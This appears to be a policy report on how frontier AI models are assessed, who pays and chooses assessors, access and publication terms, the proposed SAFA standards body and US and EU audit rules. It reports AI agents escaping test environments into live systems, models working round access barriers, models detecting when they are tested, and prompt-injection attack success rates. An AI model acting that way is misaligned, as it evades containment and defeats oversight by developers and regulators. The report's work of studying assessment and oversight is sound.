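# The role of independent academic research when regulators rely on industry-funded assessment of frontier AI models

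## How frontier AI models are assessed and who pays

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, trained and released by a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model that can write software or plan a laboratory experiment may also help someone break into a computer network or work with a dangerous virus, so these developers test each new model before release and let outside assessors do part of the testing. Governments have begun to base rules on this practice. The developer usually hires the assessor, or at least decides what the assessor can see.

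Researchers at universities and in civil society study the same models while working for neither the developer nor its assessor. People disagree about how useful these researchers are to a regulator who already has an assessor's report. Professional assessors may have taken over the researchers' job, or they may need to be checked by someone who, unlike them, doesn't depend on the developer. The answer depends largely on who does each part of an assessment, who pays them, and how freely they can discuss it afterwards.

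### What an assessment consists of

A capability test measures what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, asks models 322 questions about practical virology and compares their scores with those of human experts. A behaviour test measures what a model does in a given situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, describes a behaviour test that takes place in simulated workplaces. The model runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and the testers count how often it looks for a way round. Astra did so in 19% of runs at its maximum reasoning effort, compared with 64% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

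In safeguard tests, assessors attack a model's protections. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works. It estimated that an attacker with 15 tries per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, an assessor can review the company itself. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the risks of the AI that developers use internally, using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

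Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test settings. He also thinks the results can be quite valuable, and cites strong evidence that current models are not pursuing long-term goals of their own.

### From internal testing to published report

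OpenAI, for example, required GPT-6 Astra to pass a set of behaviour tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. It added this requirement after an incident earlier in 2026, when other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later, then paused new training for two weeks to tighten its safeguards.

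OpenAI's internal rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. To test its model Astra against this threshold, OpenAI's experts gave it the source code of a widely used browser. They could supervise for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the real product's protections. After another 12 hours, it had a working attack on the official release. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

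Two outside assessors also tested dangerous capabilities. Irregular, a security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. SecureBio, which tested biological capabilities, cut its plans to fit an agreed five business days with the model but got four, as NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure. According to AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

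OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity test produced more worrying results than Irregular's, although the targets differed, so the comparison is only rough. OpenAI's experts could run Astra with up to 64 helper agents for 41 hours on a single browser, while an outside assessor has only the time and settings that the developer allows. A regulator with only Irregular's results would have thought Astra somewhat less dangerous than OpenAI did.

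OpenAI then wrote an internal report on its safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI published a summary in the system card on 3 September 2026 and amended the card several times that month. The changes included a correction to Astra's health scores after a misconfigured test, and a warning that a test without failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

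Outsiders supplied evidence but did not make the decisions, which is roughly how the industry sees the division of labour. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, describes third-party assessments as a complement to internal teams' work, for use "where appropriate".

### Five ways to pay an assessor

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires and pays the assessor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Developers similarly have influence over assessors because they decide whether to hire them again. An assessor can reduce this influence a little through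 its payment terms. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, discloses which, and never lets payment depend on the result. These are good terms, but a developer can still choose not to hire SecureBio again.

Companies can also pay jointly through membership fees, as clothing brands do to fund the International Accord, a safety programme for garment factories. This prevents any single member from choosing a lenient inspector. But members can leave, and a body funded this way has no other source of income if it displeases all of them. An endowment only partly solves this problem. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially worth $130 million, for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, but the Board still depends on Meta for further funding.

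Developers could not opt out of a compulsory levy. American law makes public companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues want something similar for AI, but with the fund's administrator choosing the assessor as well as paying it. Who chooses matters because a company can be forced to pay for a review and still pick the reviewer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can require an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense, and in some cases the firm appoints the reviewer. Even if the administrator chose the assessor, developers could lobby over the fees and the rules.

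METR relies on philanthropy and on model access and free usage from AI developers. According to its donation page, it refuses gifts made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. This is stricter than the policy its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described, which allowed some employees to give. METR has disclosed that the access and free usage give it an incentive to keep relations with developers "cordial". Developers can withdraw this in-kind support, so the incentive exists even if none of them threatens to.

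When taxes fund assessment, the developer doesn't pay the assessor at all. Taxes support government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as private assessors such as SecureBio, which belongs to a consortium with a three-year contract to help the European Commission track chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI. Yet the British institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Across these five arrangements, the developer's influence through funding ranges from nearly complete to none, but its influence through access hardly changes unless a law deals with access separately.

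### What an assessor gets to see

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it. The paper separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combines them into three levels.

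At the first level, the assessor has black-box access, which means it can send the model inputs and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. It also gets basic information, such as the model's standing instructions, and at least 20 business days to do the assessment. This is enough to find out whether a model beats human experts on a virology test. SecureBio ran such a test on GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off, and the model outscored every expert who had taken it. On a set of protein-design tasks, the same model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. A version trained without refusals would have helped, and Charnock and colleagues include such versions at this level. However, prompting cannot rule out an ability that only an untried prompt would bring out.

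The second level adds grey-box access. The assessor can train the model further on its own data, see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and read the safety filters' responses. This lets it test whether a dangerous ability appears after someone trains the model to stop refusing. It still cannot tell whether a model behaved well because it normally does or because it recognised the test.

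That requires the third level, white-box access, which lets the assessor read and alter the model's internal states. The assessor also gets the developer's full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator, argues that outsiders need this access now because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and their written reasoning does not always show it. An assessor with white-box access can look for signs of this detection inside the model and try to suppress them. But the assessor cannot establish how the model will behave with millions of users and with tools that nobody has connected to it yet.

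"Deep access" is a looser term for everything beyond ordinary black-box use: model internals, training records, conversations with staff, and versions without safeguards, although Charnock and colleagues classify the last of these as black-box. Practice lags well behind the scheme. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model, and the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. Having no access before release ranks below all three levels. An assessor in this position, such as a university group with an ordinary paid account, tests the commercial product with its filters on and a limited number of queries, and cannot measure what the model could do without those restrictions.

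Developers have reasons for caution. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and notes on how to defeat a filter would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements would address most of these risks, and that the second level is feasible today. Evaluators face a risk too. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that an evaluator who tests through a developer's interface gives the developer its questions in readable form. The developer could then train on them. SecureBio therefore keeps some of its tasks private and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the rest.

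### Four terms that govern publication

Publication rights determine who decides whether a finding is published, when, and with what deletions. A developer may have the right to read a report before publication (prior review), remove passages (redaction), delay publication, or block it (veto).

Prior review is common and often harmless. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information. It allows them to redact that information but not unfavourable results, and it states whether the redactions affect its conclusions. Some secrecy protects the public. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, accepts withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil a test for future use. Delay can also be legitimate. Irregular is reporting the flaws that Astra found to the affected software makers,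 who need time to fix them. But if a delay runs past the release date, a regulator learns of a problem only after the model is in use.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text of METR's report on GPT-5. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that approval had not been a condition of its other reports. When a developer has an undisclosed veto, readers cannot tell whether an evaluation found no problems or the developer suppressed the findings.

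### Capture through money, ties and outlook

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests, or adopt the outlook, of those it oversees, and money is an obvious cause. NPR reported that Accenture, the consulting firm that will assess Anthropic from the inside, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies.

Careers and friendships can also influence assessors, even those who take no money from AI companies. METR has disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably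 have crossed paths with the companies. A rule that excluded all of them would leave few competent assessors.

A shared outlook is harder to identify. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, whom Kalkar and colleagues cite, warn of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and company staff hold similar views about which AI risks matter. Even an honest assessor may never test how a model treats job applicants, because everyone the assessor knows worries about bioweapons. Kalkar and colleagues come from evaluation organisations and might well get work from the wider remit they propose. People can also share a view because it is correct. The usual remedies do not address this form of capture, since a levy deals with money and recusal deals with shareholdings and close relationships. Only researchers who ask different questions can show what a shared outlook has missed.

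### What makes university research independent

University researchers seem well placed to ask independent questions about frontier AI models. Their salaries can come from the university and their project money from public or charitable grants, and academic careers reward publishing results, including those that embarrass a company. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter standard. An evaluator must be able to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and keep going when the next model arrives, all without anyone else's approval.

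Adan and colleagues assessed the independence of twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access behind them never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the coding relies on public documents, but the reasoning is not specific to Africa. The researchers count a grant as the evaluator's own resource, but a provider's free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By that measure, a university laboratory that runs on credits from the company it studies is in much the same position as METR.

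Academics can also take part in an assessment without making it independent. For one of Astra's biology tests, an academic collaborator supplied unpublished laboratory measurements, which improved the test because the answers could not have been in Astra's training data. But OpenAI set the threshold, after consulting outside experts, and reported the score.

Researchers' university affiliation is therefore little guide to how much outside research mattered in a particular case. That depends on what the researchers could see, what they could publish, and whether the regulator acted on their work.

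## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that would set common standards for testing frontier models and certify the people who audit them. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He wanted the US government to oversee the body. The three companies have since gone ahead without that oversight, which changes what the body could do and who could correct it.

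### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis had in mind a self-regulatory organization, a private body whose members pay for it and follow its rules, under federal supervision. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need first-rate engineers and enough computing power to test large models. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports from an interview that he envisions a majority-independent board that includes winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, though his essay doesn't specify an independent majority.

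The body would first choose benchmarks and set the scores above which a model counts as frontier. Developers would share such models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would then test the models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and could check whether they try to get round their guardrails or deceive people. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the US, and this requirement could apply to foreign and open models too.

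The 30 days in Hassabis's text are a maximum, not the minimum that *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release would still comply. Even 30 days include only about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that AEF-1 gives as a common minimum.

At first the body would develop its tests in consultation with the developers and revise them perhaps every quarter. It would "eventually" build up the staff to write its own held-out tests, which developers don't see in advance. Hassabis gives no date for this, but says a requirement to pass the tests could "quickly follow" once the protocol works. Developers might therefore still be helping to write the tests when passing them becomes a legal requirement.

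The body would also encourage developers to publish model cards (technical reports on their models), vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. If the risks became serious, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Models below the frontier threshold would be exempt, and Hassabis gives those from startups and academia as examples.

### The stockbrokers' regulator as a model

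Hassabis's template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses people who sell securities, monitors trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolves disputes. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry representatives. They add that people still worry about "composition drift", in which public members may acquire conflicts of interest that change the board's priorities even though the balance of seats stays the same.

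The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. Under the Securities Exchange Act, FINRA must file its proposed rule changes with the SEC, which can reject them. The SEC can also amend or delete existing rules on its own initiative. A brokerage that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty, but an investor who thinks FINRA should have punished a brokerage has no such appeal. The SEC can discipline FINRA for failing to enforce the rules, but only if someone notices the failure.

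Critics say FINRA has often been too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines are so low that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. These are opinions, although Bennett's draws on his experience inside FINRA.

In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, searched public information on client complaints, regulatory events and links to brokers from expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. One year is a short trial for a new power, and SLCG's clients may well profit from evidence of lax regulation. Still, slowness alone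 doesn't easily explain the gap, and a sceptic could repeat the count because the records were public. An AI standards body that kept its test results private would be much harder to check.

### How the government dropped out

The proposal was popular at first. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and even David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government control. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. That plan would have put the new body under the SEC.

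That plan stalled over the summer. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. If that is accurate, the administration postponed oversight without ruling it out.

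OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to AFP's report in Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, who said the companies were now proceeding without government oversight. They also said the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

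Li gives the fullest account of what SAFA would do. It would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026), the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, already does some of this work. How the two would divide it was unsettled, as was SAFA's membership. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment, and the planners expected the first round to leave out Meta and many open-source developers.

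Some of the people under discussion already have ties to assessors or developers. The candidates for science adviser included Elizabeth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISSI. If chosen, Barnes would advise a body that accredits organisations like her own. The companies hadn't approached everyone on the list, and some candidates may have dropped out.

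As of early December 2026, no established news organisation had reported that SAFA had launched. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished on 2 December, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, though the developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind. On 4 December he was at Buckingham Palace to support an industry-backed set of principles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

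### The case for an industry body

Few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model properly, and those who do are expensive to hire. Nguyen and colleagues, who criticise much of the proposal, accept that expertise has moved into the private sector and that industry could pay for and staff most of what is missing. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and his colleague Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, so they know what expertise the state can recruit.

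CAISSI's recent history supports the case for a private body. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders doubt that the centre has the skills and money to examine increasingly complex models. They have an interest in saying so. But the administration also replaced its first choice to run the centre, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. A private body could hire people like Burns without a political fight, but it would also take on their ties to the industry.

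Speed is another argument for the body. In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call". A standing body with a published protocol would be more predictable for developers, and it could revise its tests every quarter, which a legislature could not. In July Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. The companies later set a target that allowed for a 2027 start, and even that required them to give up government supervision.

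These are good arguments for using the industry's money and people, but weaker ones for letting the industry decide what counts as safe. Nguyen and colleagues would have developers pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, while neutral money would pay for the standards themselves. No money earned by an AI company could influence those standards. Read strictly, this would rule out even a compulsory levy on developers, leaving taxes and philanthropy, and Nguyen and colleagues don't say which they have in mind.

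### Objections from the Council on Foreign Relations authors

Nguyen and colleagues worry about access as well as money. A standards body that needed each developer's permission to evaluate each release could evaluate only what the developers chose to show it, however independent its board. They want contracts that tie several years of funding to several years of access, including access to unreleased models that developers use internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one.

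They also doubt that anyone can yet certify a model as safe. Benchmarks become too easy for newer models, results often lack a stated margin of uncertainty, and a developer may change a model after the test. They would rather the body certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and state plainly that its early findings are provisional. This is awkward for a scheme built around passing a test before release. Hassabis could reply that the pass becomes compulsory only after the protocol has been shown to work, but he doesn't say who would judge that, and for SAFA the only obvious candidates are the developers.

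Nguyen and colleagues were writing about a body that would report to the SEC. Their objections apply with more force to SAFA, which has no federal overseer. FINRA has legal authority to fine a brokerage or bar it from the business. SAFA's enforcement powers are unknown, according to Stan, and a private association can't by itself keep a model off the American market. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety research nonprofit LawZero, complained in July that the proposal needed a clear timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards. SAFA might eventually supply those auditors, but a government would have to make the rules mandatory.

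### Meta's objection

Meta rejects any common authority, public or private. ETV Bharat summarises Meta's position as decentralised, with each company responsible for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg has argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a survey of September's events by the law firm Fladgate.

The same survey reports that in September Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had escaped from test environments, in some cases into live systems. Whatever incentives the four companies had, they weren't enough to prevent this. Meta's reluctance to join a body that its rivals designed is easier to defend. Li reports that SAFA's standards could later apply to Meta if its models crossed the threshold, and SAFA would set that threshold.

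### Is it a cartel?

When competitors agree to hold back a product, antitrust law normally treats it with great suspicion, because customers lose the benefit of competition. Hassabis's body could coordinate such an agreement. Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could work together on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that it could look like "moat digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

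The suspicion doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that many of these views on safety are "very genuinely held", but he thinks companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, which customers can run and modify on their own machines, were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Safety rules with high fixed costs would hurt the makers of cheaper models more than OpenAI. A slowdown would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

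Hassabis's answer is to exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most small companies the cost of assessment. The exemption wouldn't help a challenger four months behind, which would soon cross the threshold. A better reply is that rivals often write standards together. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, gives building codes and electrical products as examples, and argues that the existence of so many standards bodies would be hard to explain if lawsuits after the fact were enough to deal with dangerous products. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. If he is right, developers can cooperate on testing without the waiver that Ferguson distrusts.

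On this reading, the objection is strongest against a coordinated slowdown, which isn't among SAFA's reported functions. Common rules for testing and incident reports look much more like a building code, and accreditation falls somewhere between. An assessor who annoys OpenAI can now still work for Google. If the three companies jointly controlled accreditation, that assessor could lose all three as clients at once, and without an agency like the SEC, no public body would have a duty to hear an appeal.

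### What outside researchers would get

Neither Hassabis's essay nor the reporting on SAFA mentions a right for university and civil-society researchers to test a frontier model, see the results of an assessment, or publish anything about it.

Professors might get some board seats as independent experts under Hassabis's plan, but he reserves none for universities or civil society and doesn't define "independent". A Turing Award wouldn't prove independence, since Yann LeCun received his while he was Facebook's chief AI scientist. Press reports on SAFA list candidates for chief executive, chair and science adviser, but don't describe how the companies would fill any other board seats.

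Researchers might also help to write tests. Hassabis wants the body to promote "an ecosystem of third-party auditors" who would help with assessments and develop new benchmarks. A university laboratory could do this work, but it would then be an assessor, with a client and probably a confidentiality agreement. Hassabis doesn't mention grants for researchers who want to choose their own questions, or a procedure for them to challenge tests they think are badly designed.

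Developers would publish model cards, which they write themselves, but Hassabis doesn't say in his essay whether the body would release its own scores or announce that a model had failed. SAFA's rules on incident reporting could be more useful to researchers, because a public register of incidents would let them do for AI what SLCG did for brokerages. However, nothing in the reporting indicates whether the public would see the incident reports.

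Academia appears in the essay only in the exemption for models that academics build. A university that trains its own small model would be spared an assessment, but the exemption doesn't help a university that wants to study Google's Gemini. Accreditation might help such a university if SAFA opened it to academic groups and developers agreed to give access to anyone accredited. It could also do harm by giving developers a respectable reason to turn away everyone else.

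Nguyen and colleagues offer researchers considerably more. Under their plan, public-interest institutions would run the evaluations and coordinate evaluators in governments, nonprofits and universities. These institutions could be, for example, the defence research organisation RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights nonprofit. Public-interest groups would have reserved seats, and protected funds would pay for work on subjects such as privacy. But the plan would also keep some findings confidential to the developer, and Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would decide which ones.

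## Laws and pledges that make developers hire their own assessors

SAFA has no legal backing, but governments have begun to press developers in other ways to submit to outside assessment. By December 2026, Illinois and California had passed laws on such assessment, six companies had signed a pledge at the White House, a bill was before Congress, and the EU had a code of practice that most leading developers had signed. Under all five measures, a developer picks its own assessor. The measures differ in how independent the assessor must be, what it can see and who reads its report.

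### Where each one stands

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four commitments: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

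The accord had no dates until 3 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the year. Each company has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, so an auditor may have no settled standards to audit against for up to a month. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditor to finish.

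Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators had planned to start the audits in 2027. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that they also changed the rules on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others.

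California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates an official status for assessors without requiring anyone to use them. Under the final statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish its criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. Earlier drafts gave developers a reason to hire an IVO, because a court would have presumed that the maker of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped that presumption, and a court may now treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with its own independence standards, according to CIO Dive. Kalkar and colleagues give 2029 as the deadline for registering.

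Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it in September as pending before a House committee. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. These include extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

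| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary; auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028; audits optional | Bill | Voluntary to sign; already in use |
| Who chooses the assessor | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer |
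| Who pays | Not specified | Developer may pay | Developer may pay, at market rates | Developer, by implication | Not specified |
| Meaning of "independent" | Undefined | No financial interest in either direction; no pay tied to results | No dependence or control; no pay tied to results | Independent of the AI industry; details left to regulation | External, with set qualifications |
| Guaranteed access | None | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Adequate access, information and time |
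| Publication | No duty | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No findings; IVOs report on methods and funding to the state | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
| Outside researchers | Not mentioned | May report incidents, like anyone else | Universities may be auditors; the agency may consult them | May report incidents, like anyone else | Free access for some evaluators after release |

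### How a paid auditor can be independent

Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer pay its auditor a fee but forbids either of them to have a financial interest in the other. For example, OpenAI could pay an auditing firm a flat $2 million, half on signing and half on delivery, but it could not promise a bonus for a clean report, hire a firm that owned OpenAI shares, or buy shares in the firm. The auditor must also list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

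The difficult cases involve benefits that are neither a fee nor a shareholding, such as Accenture's business relationship with Anthropic or the free model usage that some evaluators receive. SB 315 doesn't define "financial interest". The federal independence rules for accountants who audit public companies separately restrict financial interests, business relationships and consulting work. A developer's lawyer could argue that the Illinois act names only financial interests and so permits the other two. The state's attorney general could reply that the act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which have their own independence rules. Nobody has tested either argument, because no audit has taken place under the act.

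Under either reading, the auditor could still hope to be hired again. The act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically or keep one for a minimum term, and auditors don't need a licence. A developer that disliked its 2028 report could hire a different auditor for 2029.

California's criteria are somewhat broader. The state agency must consider whether an IVO's operations and management are independent of the company it assesses, and whether the IVO manages its other financial relationships. But the agency has not yet turned these considerations into rules.

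The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses two standards of independence. For a yearly compliance audit, it copies the Illinois rule almost word for word. For an IVO, which would need a federal licence, it requires independence from the whole AI industry. A firm that assessed Google while depending on consulting income from Anthropic might satisfy the Illinois rule and still fail this test. But an IVO would earn its assessment fees from AI developers, so hardly any commercial body could qualify if regulators read the requirement strictly. A loose reading would add little to the Illinois rule. The bill leaves the question to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the rules.

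The accord doesn't define what counts as an independent assessor. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) asks for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and doesn't elaborate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord neither establishes a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a common testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from the accreditation she favours, but the quoted text supports her factual point.

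Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, an institute that promotes and pilots AI audits, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. He too has an interest in the demand for audits, although AVERI accepts only usage credits, not cash, from frontier developers. His rule would remove auditors' incentive to please developers in order to be rehired, which bans on shareholdings and bonuses do not. None of the five texts includes it. Illinois requires developers to pay a fee in proportion to the cost of running the act, but the money goes to the state's emergency management agency, not to auditors.

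### Checking compliance or judging safety

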